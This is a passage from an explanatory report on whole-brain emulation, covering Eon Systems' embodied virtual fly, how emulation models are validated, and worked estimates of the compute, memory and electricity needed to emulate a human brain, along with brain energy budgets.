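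*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) adds learning to the model, changes the minimum number of synapses for a connection to count, and reverses the sign of 44 neurons. With those settings, the model fully reproduced 8 of 13 of Shiu's benchmark results, partly reproduced 3 and failed on 2. Errors in the map also matter. In the brain and nerve cord map used by *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, the cells that store odour memories have about 37 outgoing synaptic links each, compared with about 200 in an earlier map.

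### Eon Systems' virtual fly

On 8 March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues had reported the same figure for predictions from their model, which had no body.

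Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the system as an integration of published parts. The brain model takes its wiring from the connectome and runs on Shiu's equations. The connectome also constrained the visual system, for which the company used flyvis. The body is NeuroMechFly, a model with 87 joints that runs in a physics simulator. Walking comes from controllers trained separately to imitate the movements of real flies.

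Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches or tastes into activity in the matching sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads a few of the model's output neurons. One pair of neuron types steers, another type sets the forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each output they used should affect movement. The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns, cleans itself or eats, but the trained controllers determine how its legs move.

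Eon calls the visual input somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The company also acknowledges that the model has no plasticity, so the fly cannot learn where the food is, and no hunger or other internal state to change its response to sugar. Eon says the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole repertoire.

Critics doubted that even the visible behaviour depended on the fly's wiring. Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The combination walked like a fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia says any random network connected to the body in this way might do the same. The article reports that Eon also used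 reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon says it used controllers trained by imitation and set the connections by hand. On either account, the ability to walk came from training, not from the connectome.

Brunton's experiment has weaknesses too. In the published reviews of *The digital sphinx*, one reviewer notes that Eon had released no paper or code, so the group had no defined target to refute. The reviewer also asks the group to run a test it had proposed but not done, replacing the worm's wiring with a random network. Another points out that worms move rhythmically, so their circuits may have helped with walking.

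Shuffling the weights would also be a fair test of Eon's fly. Shiu's team did this for the brain model's response to sugar, but Eon's account includes no such test of the fly with a body. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and might be better called a digital twin or an embodied model. It also falls short of a minimal emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria, because it gives every neuron the same electrical properties and so barely represents the diversity of cell types.

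The release of the male fly's connectome inspired further demonstrations in September 2026, including a virtual fly that plays the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from the senses to movement. The game-playing fly, for instance, had trained on one piece of music and could not play others.

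### How to judge whether a model is right

A simulated fly that walks is weak evidence that the model works like a real brain, because many different systems can produce the same movement. Comparing the model's activity with a real brain's is a more demanding test. ZAPBench, a benchmark that Google Research and its partners released in 2025, contains about two hours of activity from some 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. A program receives a stretch of the recording and must predict the next 30 seconds or so. Janelia and its partners are mapping the same fish's connectome, so researchers will be able to test whether knowing the wiring improves the predictions.

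Prediction alone does not show that a model works like the brain. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted up to about 20 seconds of activity, although nothing in them represented a real synapse or ion channel. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation, not an emulation. ZAPBench also cannot test the timing of single spikes, because it measures calcium, which rises after a neuron fires, and takes only about one image a second.

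Perturbations reveal more about causes. A researcher can silence a neuron in the animal and in the model, then compare the results. A program trained only on which neurons tend to be active together will usually predict the result incorrectly, because its training data never included the circuit with a part removed. Many of Shiu's tests were of this kind, and so are Randi's measurements in worms. A model that passed such tests across a whole nervous system, including under conditions absent from its training data, would much more plausibly count as an emulation.

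Any such test also needs a margin of error, which Sandberg and Bostrom would set at the brain's own noise. That noise was considerable in Schuhknecht's recordings, where one neuron's responses to identical spikes from its partner typically varied by 39% of their average size. To apply this standard, researchers could give an animal the same stimulus many times and check whether the model's responses differ from the animal's by more than the animal's differ from each other.

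Small errors can pass this test at every synapse and still add up. Random errors partly cancel when a neuron sums thousands of inputs, but if a model made every excitatory synapse 10% too strong, the errors would all push in the same direction, and the network might become unstable or settle into a different pattern of activity. The test therefore has to cover whole circuits and behaviour over long periods, as well as single synapses.

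A human copy would be especially hard to check. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers could not perturb the original afterwards, and they could not silence a living person's neurons one by one beforehand. They could compare the copy only with recordings and tests made before death and with other people's memories of the person. Confidence in the copy would depend largely on how well the same method had worked in animals.

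### Learning the rule from small animals

Recording a living brain in full would avoid much of this guesswork, but nobody has done it in any animal. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain or half of a worm's neurons, at no more than about 30 images a second. Existing sensors can detect only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals that nervous systems use.

Recording every neuron in a human brain is physically as well as technically difficult. The brain has 86,000 times as many neurons as the most that have been recorded at once in a mouse, and most lie too deep for a microscope to distinguish. Enough electrodes to reach them all would damage the tissue being measured. Doctors record from single neurons in some patients, but only for clinical reasons and in tiny volumes of tissue.

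The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* therefore proposes learning how structure relates to function in animals where both can be measured. Researchers would record neural activity in a worm, fly or young fish while it behaves, stimulate its neurons and note the effects, then map the same animal's connectome and important molecules. With enough animals, they could train a model to predict how a neuron or synapse behaves from how it looks. They would test the model on animals not used in training, and eventually apply it to a mammal whose structure they had mapped but whose activity they had only partly recorded.

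In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed to determine how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. The worm is cheap to study. It is also useful because as many as 40 to 50% of its synaptic connections can differ between individuals, and a good rule for turning wiring into a model should predict how those differences change behaviour.

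It is uncertain whether this will transfer to humans. Most of the worm's neurons do not produce ordinary spikes. Mineault adds that flies have highly stereotyped brains whose function depends largely on wiring, while the function of the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. A rule that works for flies might therefore miss the features that distinguish one person from another. Measurements like Holler's will also be needed in mammals, including in samples of human tissue from surgery.

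### What a human emulation would lose without the missing parts

Without plasticity, a human emulation could use old memories but form no lasting new ones. It might hold a thought while its neurons kept firing, then lose it when their activity changed. It would be worse off than Henry Molaison, who could no longer remember new events after brain surgery in 1953 but still learned new motor skills. The emulation could not learn those skills either, because they also depend on changes in synapses.

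Adding plasticity with an inaccurate learning rule could be worse than leaving it out. Each experience would introduce small errors into the synapses, so an initially faithful copy could gradually lose the original's memories or become unstable. Modellers would have to supply the rule themselves. Even for odour learning in the fly, *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* relies on several components that come from neither the connectome nor Shiu's model.

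Losing neuromodulation would be almost as serious. The brain uses it to move between sleep and waking and to adjust attention, mood and motivation. A copy without it might be stuck in whatever state its fixed parameters produced. Dopamine also helps determine which synapses change after a reward, so losing this effect would impair learning. Shiu's model treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory cells, which may be acceptable for simulating a feeding reflex but would hardly be adequate for simulating a person's emotions.

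The effect of omitting glia is harder to estimate. A program does not need glia to deliver nutrients or remove waste. But glia also clear transmitter from around synapses and regulate the ions neurons depend on, and some respond to neural activity and influence how synapses change. Modellers can build these effects into the neurons' parameters if the effects are steady. But if they depend on recent brain activity, a model without glia may behave well for a few seconds and go wrong over hours or days.

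A body provides a brain with muscles, senses and internal signals such as hunger, pain and heartbeat. People with severe paralysis can still think and remember, so an emulation would not need realistic limbs to have a mind. But it would need input in a form its neurons could use, because they developed with a particular pair of eyes and set of nerves. Eon's engineers could set a few such connections by hand for a fly. For a human, they would have to reproduce the signals on about a million fibres in each optic nerve alone, or rely on the emulated brain to adapt to a new code, which it could do only if its plasticity worked.

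## The computing power, memory and electricity an emulation needs

A computer has to solve the modellers' equations for every neuron and synapse for as long as the emulation runs. It needs enough processing power to update the model, enough memory to hold it, and links fast enough to carry spikes between its chips. Engineers measure processing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs each second. The estimates below cover only running a finished model. Fitting a model to data can also take a lot of computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues found too little published evidence to estimate how much.

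### Why estimates range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for emulating a human brain. The range is wide because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Finer detail means more parts to track, since each neuron has thousands of synapses and each synapse contains thousands of protein molecules. Smaller parts also tend to change faster, so the program must update them more often.

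The least detailed models in the range track only the average activity of groups of neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a network of spiking neurons needs about 10^18 FLOP/s, and a model with compartments and ion channels about 10^22. The most detailed model in the range would track how protein complexes are distributed inside each cell. Simulating individual atoms would take even more computing power. Atomic simulations usually cover nanoseconds, and at most a few microseconds, while many ion channels take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron atom by atom for a useful length of time.

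In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He thought that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that a need for more than 10^21 was unlikely. The lower figure is near the bottom of the roadmap's range, but it assumes that the software can use any method that works. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's own method, including steps that an engineer would leave out, so it may need far more computing power.

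### A worked example

Suppose that a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, the low end of the usual estimates, and that its neurons follow the same leaky integrate-and-fire equations as the fly model. The simplest program is time-stepped. It updates every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per second of brain time. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a cost of 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for a neuron of this kind. The upper figure works out at four operations per update. If a synapse also takes four, because its effect has to fade gradually after each spike, the costs are:

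neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 10^4 × 4 ≈ 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

synapses: 10^14 × 10^4 × 4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The synapses take 99.9% of the work, and most of it is unnecessary. In several large simulations neurons fire about eight times a second on average. At that rate, a synapse receives a spike in only eight of the 10,000 steps. An event-driven program updates the synapse only then. It need not lose accuracy by waiting, because the effect of the previous spike fades along a known curve, and the program can work out what remains in a single calculation. The synapses then cost:

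10^14 × 8 × 4 = 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s

If the program still updates the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds, the total is about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, some 600 times less than before. Many simulators already mix the two methods in this way. With 10^15 synapses, the total would be 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the time-stepped version and 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the event-driven one.

Event-driven methods save less computation when the neuron models are more detailed. The variables in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the ion channels that produce a spike, change continuously, so a program cannot simply leave a neuron alone until its next input arrives. In dense networks with high firing rates, tracking the events can also use up much of the saving.

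Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the requirements for two kinds of model. Their lower-bound scenario resembles the example above. Their "moderately complex" scenario gives each neuron five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley channels, and synapses that grow stronger or weaker for up to a few seconds after use. One such compartment can require 1,000 operations per millisecond, so the neurons of a human brain would need about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, not counting synapses. Neither scenario includes lasting plasticity, neuromodulation or glia.

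By the same estimates, a single modern graphics processor (GPU) could emulate the brain of a worm or a fly, a fairly small group of GPUs could emulate a mouse brain, and a human brain would require a very large cluster. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In 2024 the AI company xAI assembled a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 FLOP/s, at lower numerical precision. Both machines have more than 200 times the arithmetic speed that the event-driven example requires, and the xAI cluster also exceeds the time-stepped total. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a detailed electrical model, 10^22 FLOP/s, is about 100 times the xAI cluster's peak.

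### Why memory and links are the bottleneck

These comparisons make the task look easier than it is, because a computer has to store every synapse whether or not a spike is passing through it. Event-driven computing saves arithmetic but not memory. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) placed 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte GPU. That allows about 25 bytes per synapse for its strength, its delay, the neuron it acts on and the program's records. At this density, 10^14 synapses need 2.5 petabytes (2.5 million gigabytes). The neurons, at 20 bytes each, add less than a thousandth of that. El Capitan has about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, which is enough for 10^14 synapses but not for 10^15.

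Some simulators don't store the wiring. Each time a neuron fires, they generate its connections from a random rule that always gives that neuron the same ones. This works for a network with random wiring but cannot work for a copy of a particular brain, whose wiring follows no such rule.

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, can read about 3.4 terabytes from it per second, and has a peak of about 10^15 low-precision FLOP/s. One can use these figures to calculate how many chips the example would need to run in real time if memory capacity, memory bandwidth or computing speed were the only constraint. The calculation assumes the program reads 4 bytes per synapse at every time step, or 25 bytes whenever a spike arrives.

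| Resource | H100 chips needed, time-stepped | H100 chips needed, event-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4,000 | 7 |
| Reading the synapses from memory | 1.2 million | 6,000 |
| Storing the synapses | 31,000 | 31,000 |

Seven chips could do the event-driven arithmetic, but storing the data would take 31,000, and their processors would be idle more than 99.9% of the time. Large AI models use the same chips far more efficiently because they apply each stored number to many inputs at once. An emulated synapse has a single input, so the chip fetches the synapse's data for only a few operations.

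GPUs also work best on dense tables of numbers, which represent networks where every unit connects to every other. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, point out that the energy needed to process such tables grows with the square of the number of neurons, while a brain's energy use grows only in proportion to that number. A full table for 86 billion neurons would have 7 × 10^21 entries, about 70 million for every actual synapse. Simulators therefore store only the connections that exist, and lose much of the GPU's speed advantage.

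Communication between chips causes further delays. A spike takes up only a few bytes, but the neurons it affects may be spread over thousands of chips, and each chip needs the latest spikes before it can compute the next interval. Golosio and colleagues call this communication the main bottleneck in large simulations of point neurons. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, roughly halved the heaviest traffic between any of their GPUs by carefully choosing which neurons should share a chip.

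Newer hardware has made the imbalance worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has improved about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and link bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, these rates multiply arithmetic speed by about 59,000, memory bandwidth by about 110 and link bandwidth by about 29. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of the Earth Simulator, a leading Japanese machine of 2004, but only 540 times its memory.

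### The largest runs so far

Several groups have simulated networks about as large as a human brain, but all of the simulations ran slower than real time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an early one with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, run on an IBM Blue Gene/Q supercomputer. It took 388 seconds to compute one second of activity.

Lu and colleagues' human-sized model at Fudan University, described earlier, has 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. It ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. The number of spikes rose more than fourfold but the computing time less than doubled, so much of that time went to work the program does at every step, regardless of spikes.

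The group used steps of 1 millisecond to save time. Over one simulated second, the neurons' voltages differed by around 5% from those calculated with steps a thousand times shorter, and the error tends to grow in longer runs. This error is acceptable for comparing the model with brain scans, which was its purpose, but an emulation would have to run for years. The model also leaves out signal delays and learning. Lu and colleagues attribute its low number of synapses per neuron to limits on memory access and communication. Golosio and colleagues add that it does not store information on individual synapses, which an emulation must do.

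Golosio and colleagues did store each synapse. Their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. Each neuron received 11,250 randomly wired connections, a realistic number for the cortex. Based on the run's memory use, they project that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, close to the scale of the human cortex, but they have not run such a network. Their list of future work includes an efficient way to load a complete connectome from a file, which a copy of a particular brain needs, and a way to add and remove synapses across many GPUs, which the copy probably needs to keep learning as a brain does.

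A run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated fewer neurons in much more detail. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. The full-scale run used all 158,976 of Fugaku's nodes, each a small computer. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that the model ran 32 times slower than real time. Detailed models often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

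Arkhipov expects that a similar model of a macaque's entire brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku. He warned that running a model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate. The mouse model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and only crude sensory input. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections from many animals, so it simulates a typical mouse cortex rather than emulating the brain of one mouse.

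| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/Q network | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Supercomputer | 1/388 |
| Fudan human-scale model | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 1/65 to 1/119 |
| Macaque visual cortex, by Golosio and colleagues | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | About 1/15 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | About 10 million | 26 billion | 158,976 nodes | 1/32 |

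The macaque model has about 1/20,000 as many neurons as the Fudan model but still runs much slower than real time. A smaller network is not automatically fast, because the chips must still exchange spikes at every interval.

### Neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic chips address the memory problem by keeping each neuron's data beside the circuits that use it. They do most of their work only when a spike arrives. Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts, according to Intel. About 75 such machines could hold as many neurons as a human brain, but with only about 110 synapses per neuron. Holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780 machines, which would draw about 2 megawatts at maximum power.

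An older design gives a similar result. *Scalability in Neural Control of Musculoskeletal Robots* (2016) reports that one SpiNNaker chip, developed in Manchester, uses about 1 watt and can run roughly 10,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in real time. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need 8.6 million chips and 8.6 megawatts. The design allows at most about 65,000 chips in one system, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond any SpiNNaker machine that could be built.

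Chinese groups have built more recent systems. *China Builds World’s Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes Darwin Monkey, a machine from Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab that simulates billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses. In July 2026 a Peking University team presented a chip that stores data and computes in the same memory array. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reports that the team compared it with Nvidia's A100 and intends it for modelling complex brain structures in real time. Even with faster chips, a human emulation would still need thousands of them and fast links between them.

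Neuromorphic hardware also restricts the model. A chip that runs simple neurons on little power may be unable to simulate compartments, neuropeptides or a new learning rule. A general-purpose GPU is less efficient, but its owner can change the equations in software. As long as nobody knows which details an emulation needs, that flexibility justifies using much more electricity.

### The size of the electricity bill

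If each of the 14,012 GPUs in the Fudan run drew 300 watts, a typical figure for data-centre cards of that class, together they would have drawn 4.2 megawatts, about 210,000 times the 20 watts a brain uses. The GPUs needed 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, so each simulated second would have used about 270 megajoules (4.2 MW × 65 s), nearly 14 million times the 20 joules a brain uses in that time.

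At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a human brain would cost about $17.50 a year to run, while the electricity to simulate a year of brain time in the Fudan model would cost about $240 million. The simulation would take 65 years. Finishing it in one year would require 270 megawatts and a machine 65 times as fast. Adding GPUs might not achieve that speed, because more chips also mean more communication. The estimate leaves out cooling, the cost of the GPUs and the many synapses missing from the model.

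Better use of newer chips could reduce the electricity bill. If the 31,000 H100s in the example above drew 700 watts each and the connections between them were fast enough, the model would run in real time on about 22 megawatts, which would cost $19 million a year. Unlike the brain's energy use, which is fixed, an emulation's depends on the hardware and on how much detail the model contains.

### Does energy rule emulation out?

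Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that superhuman AI would need more energy than anyone could supply. They start from the energy needed to simulate a brain. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, used 270 kilowatts to run 10 million neurons of a cortical circuit. Computing one second of activity took over eight hours, about 30,000 times longer than in a living brain.

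Stiefel and Coggan multiply the power by 10,000 to reach the size of a human brain, which gives 2.7 gigawatts. Correcting for speed gives about 7.8 × 10^13 joules for each second of thought, so running such a model in real time would take 78 terawatts, around 65 times the generating capacity of the United States. They then multiply by the number of people in the world and by three to estimate the needs of a superintelligence, but those steps don't apply to a single emulation.

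Their later totals are four times too high because of an arithmetic slip. They put the brain's power at 12 watts, and 2.7 gigawatts is about 2.25 × 10^8 times that, but they use a ratio of 9 × 10^8. A factor of four makes little difference to a gap this large. It matters more whether the Blue Brain run is the right starting point.

The run was inefficient even for its time. By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, it performed about 5 billion FLOP/s per watt, compared with 80 billion for Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when they wrote. The same calculation might have used 15 times less energy on Frontier, if memory access did not limit it.

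The Fugaku run used about an eighth as much energy per neuron as the Blue Brain run. Based on Fugaku's full-load draw of roughly 30 megawatts, simulating each neuron for one second used about 96 joules, compared with 780 in the Blue Brain run. This comparison is rough because the two models differ in detail. The slowdown fell much further, from 30,000-fold to 32-fold, mostly because Fugaku is a bigger machine.

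The choice of model matters far more than the choice of machine. Per second of brain time, the Fudan model used almost 300,000 times less energy than Stiefel and Coggan's estimate. Stiefel and Coggan had allowed for a roughly 1,000-fold saving from leaving out precise biological detail. The table compares these estimates, each scaled to one human-sized brain running in real time.

| Basis of the estimate | Detail | Power | Electricity per year |
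|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point, scaled to 10^14 synapses | Point neurons | 2 megawatts | $1.8 million |
| SpiNNaker, scaled to 86 billion neurons | Point neurons | 8.6 megawatts | $7.5 million |
| 31,000 H100 chips | Point neurons | 22 megawatts | $19 million |
| Fudan run | Point neurons, too few synapses | 270 megawatts | $240 million |
| Fugaku run, scaled by neurons | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | 8 terawatts | $7 trillion |
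| Stiefel and Coggan | Detailed cells | 78 terawatts | $68 trillion |

The estimates in the last two rows are probably too high, because they are based on every human neuron being as complex as one in a mouse's cortex. About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and most of those are small cells with few branches. Even so, no plausible adjustment would reduce the detailed models' requirements to those of the simple ones.

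Stiefel and Coggan would reject the rows with lower requirements. They say point neurons "will certainly not suffice", because a real neuron also processes information in its dendrites, its genes and its networks of molecules. If they are right, real-time emulation is impractical on present hardware. But they offer no test of how much of this detail affects what a person thinks or does, and the fly model has already predicted some behaviour without it. Chiel and colleagues repeated the energy estimate in 2026, but this is not independent support because Coggan is an author of both papers.

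Future hardware may change the result. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 scenarios by randomly choosing the level of detail, the project's budget, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience would be ready. He combined them with Koomey's law, the historical trend of computers performing more operations per joule over time. In most scenarios, the first emulations used much more energy than a brain, and in some they used more than the world's entire electricity supply. When neuroscience was the last requirement to be met, however, computers had often become so efficient by then that an emulation needed very little power.

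Sandberg warns that these results largely reflect his own guesses about the inputs. They still show that the energy an emulation needs depends heavily on its level of detail. A government or a large company could already afford the electricity for an emulation with simple neurons. An emulation as detailed as the Blue Brain model would need hardware many thousands of times more efficient, or would have to run very slowly.

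### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a lower bound on the energy that ordinary computers use. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Conventional processors erase bits all the time, because most of their operations discard the inputs.

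If each arithmetic operation erases 100 bits, the event-driven example above could in principle run on 2 milliwatts and the time-stepped version on about 1 watt. A detailed electrical model at 10^22 FLOP/s would need at least 2.9 kilowatts, and a model at 10^30 FLOP/s at least 290 gigawatts. The limit would therefore allow simple neuron models to run on well under 20 watts, but a conventional computer at room temperature could not run a very detailed emulation on that much power. Today's machines are far above the limit; on the same assumption, Frontier uses about 40 million times the minimum energy for each operation.

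Cooling the computer lowers the Landauer limit, but going from 300 K to 3 K lowers it only by a factor of 100, and the refrigerator uses energy too. Reversible computers would avoid the limit by never erasing information. Sandberg found that after 2050 his projected trends increasingly reach or pass the limit, so progress would have to slow down unless engineers adopted reversible operations. Stiefel and Coggan accept that reversible computing is possible in principle but doubt that it could be fast enough.

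### How close the brain is to its own limit

Writers on AI disagree about how much more efficient than a brain any machine could be. At first sight, there is ample room for improvement. If the brain's 20 watts power 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events a second, each event uses 7 million to 70 million times the Landauer minimum.

People who think the brain is near its practical limit reply that this minimum applies to one bit, erased slowly and unreliably, and that a synapse has the harder task of passing on a signal of graded strength by letting charged ions through a membrane. The random variation in a flow of N ions grows with the square root of N, so the number of strengths the receiving cell can tell apart also grows roughly with the square root of N. To distinguish 256 strengths, or 8 bits, a synapse needs about 65,000 ions. At a tenth of an electronvolt per ion, that makes 10^-15 joules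 per event, or 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

The estimate also includes the energy needed to send signals along roughly a million kilometres of axons and dendrites. If sending a bit takes some minimum energy per nanometre, the wiring uses about another watt. The brain would then use only 10 or 20 times the practical minimum for a device of the same size doing the same work, so engineers could not expect to improve on its efficiency by a large factor.

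Critics have objected to each step of this argument. The result depends on how precise the synapses are. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the figure behind the storage estimate quoted earlier, a synapse needs only about 700 ions, and the energy used by the synapses falls a hundredfold. Defenders answer that a minority of large, precise synapses account for most of the energy. Critics also deny that the energy per nanometre is a law of nature, since ordinary network cable carries bits over 100 metres using less energy than the rule implies, although a cable is far thicker than an axon.

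A more basic objection is that the argument considers only how efficiently a machine could perform the brain's signalling, when another method might solve the same problems with less signalling. This objection is strong for AI designed from scratch. It applies less to an emulation, which would copy any wasteful signalling too.

Much of this debate is about how quickly AI will improve, and some critics consider energy efficiency irrelevant to that question. An aircraft uses more fuel than a bird, but people pay for the fuel because of what the aircraft can do. Similarly, someone might run an emulation that uses a million times as much power as a brain if they valued its work at more than the $19 million a year in the H100 example.

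### Whether a digital computer is the wrong medium

Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, gives a reason to expect digital copies of brains to remain resource-intensive. Engineers make a digital computer's program independent of the material of its parts by treating each part as having just two states and ignoring everything else about it. Chirimuuta compares this to signalling with a forearm. Someone who uses only "up" and "down" sends one bit, while someone who uses the angle of the arm can send many more, at the risk of being misread. The second code conveys more information with the same arm but is harder to transfer to a different object.

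Energy was scarce throughout the evolution of brains, so Chirimuuta expects natural selection to have favoured the second kind of code. Neurons do much of their signalling through local chemical reactions that use little energy, and use more energy-intensive spikes where signals must travel far or arrive at a precise time. If evolution put these chemical details to use, a model that ignores them will lose some of the brain's abilities, but including them takes a great deal of computation because the model must calculate what the molecules in a cell do by themselves. Chirimuuta concludes that brain-like function probably requires something close to living tissue. The philosopher Paul Thagard uses a related argument about energy to question whether minds are independent of what they are made of.

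The first half of the argument is well founded. Chirimuuta cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who found that analogue circuits can in principle compute with far less energy and fewer parts than digital ones, though digital circuits are much more precise. The second half is less secure, because a neuron may use thousands of molecules to produce an effect that a few equations describe well enough, in which case an emulation can leave the molecules out. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists have not settled how much detail they can omit, and mentions a study by Arkhipov's group in which an extremely simplified model of the cortex performed surprisingly well.

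Her conclusion also depends on defining "feasible" as possible with the resources people can reasonably expect to have, excluding speculation about unrealistic new technologies. By that standard, the megawatt models in the table are feasible and the terawatt models are not. Analogue neuromorphic chips might recover some of the brain's advantage by using voltages in a circuit to represent voltages in a cell. But no two analogue circuits behave identically, so an emulation that relied on them would be harder to copy precisely to another machine.

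## How limited energy shaped the brain

The human brain evolved to run on about 20 watts, but an emulation might draw megawatts. Scarce energy may explain why neurons fire rarely, or why synapses often fail to pass on a signal. If so, changing these features might improve an emulation with plenty of electricity, but it could do harm if they serve another purpose. Determining whether energy explains them requires knowing what the brain spends its energy on.

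### Where the energy goes

A neuron keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane and most potassium ions inside, and this imbalance powers its signals like a charged battery. When the neuron fires, or a synapse excites it, channels open and sodium flows in. The neuron uses energy afterwards, when pumps in its membrane restore the imbalance. Each pump cycle moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, and consumes one molecule of ATP, which cells make from glucose and oxygen.

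Some sodium leaks in even when a neuron is silent, so the pumps must keep running to maintain its resting voltage. Synapses also need ATP to release transmitter and recycle it. Glial cells called astrocytes take up glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, process it and return it to the neurons, which package it for release again. The remaining energy goes to upkeep, such as replacing proteins and carrying materials along axons.

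Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, calculated this energy use for the rat's cortex from how many ions each event lets through and how often it happens. They were correcting a 2001 budget based on measurements of the squid's giant axon. In that axon, sodium still flows in while potassium flows out, so a spike takes about four times the minimum amount of sodium. Later recordings showed that neurons in the mammalian cortex need only 24% more than the minimum. The correction lowered the estimated share of signalling energy used by spikes from 47% to 21%, and raised the share used by receptors on the receiving side of synapses from 34% to 50%.

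Other budgets divide the energy very differently. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives one for the human cortex. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most synapses, and white matter, which consists mainly of long-distance axons.

| Budget | Spikes and synapses | Resting voltages | Upkeep |
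|---|---|---|---|
| Human cortex, Lennie | 13% | 38% | Nearly half |
| Rat cortex, Howarth and colleagues | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Grey matter, Jamadar and colleagues | 70% | 20% | 11% |
| White matter, Jamadar and colleagues | 18% | 58% | 24% |

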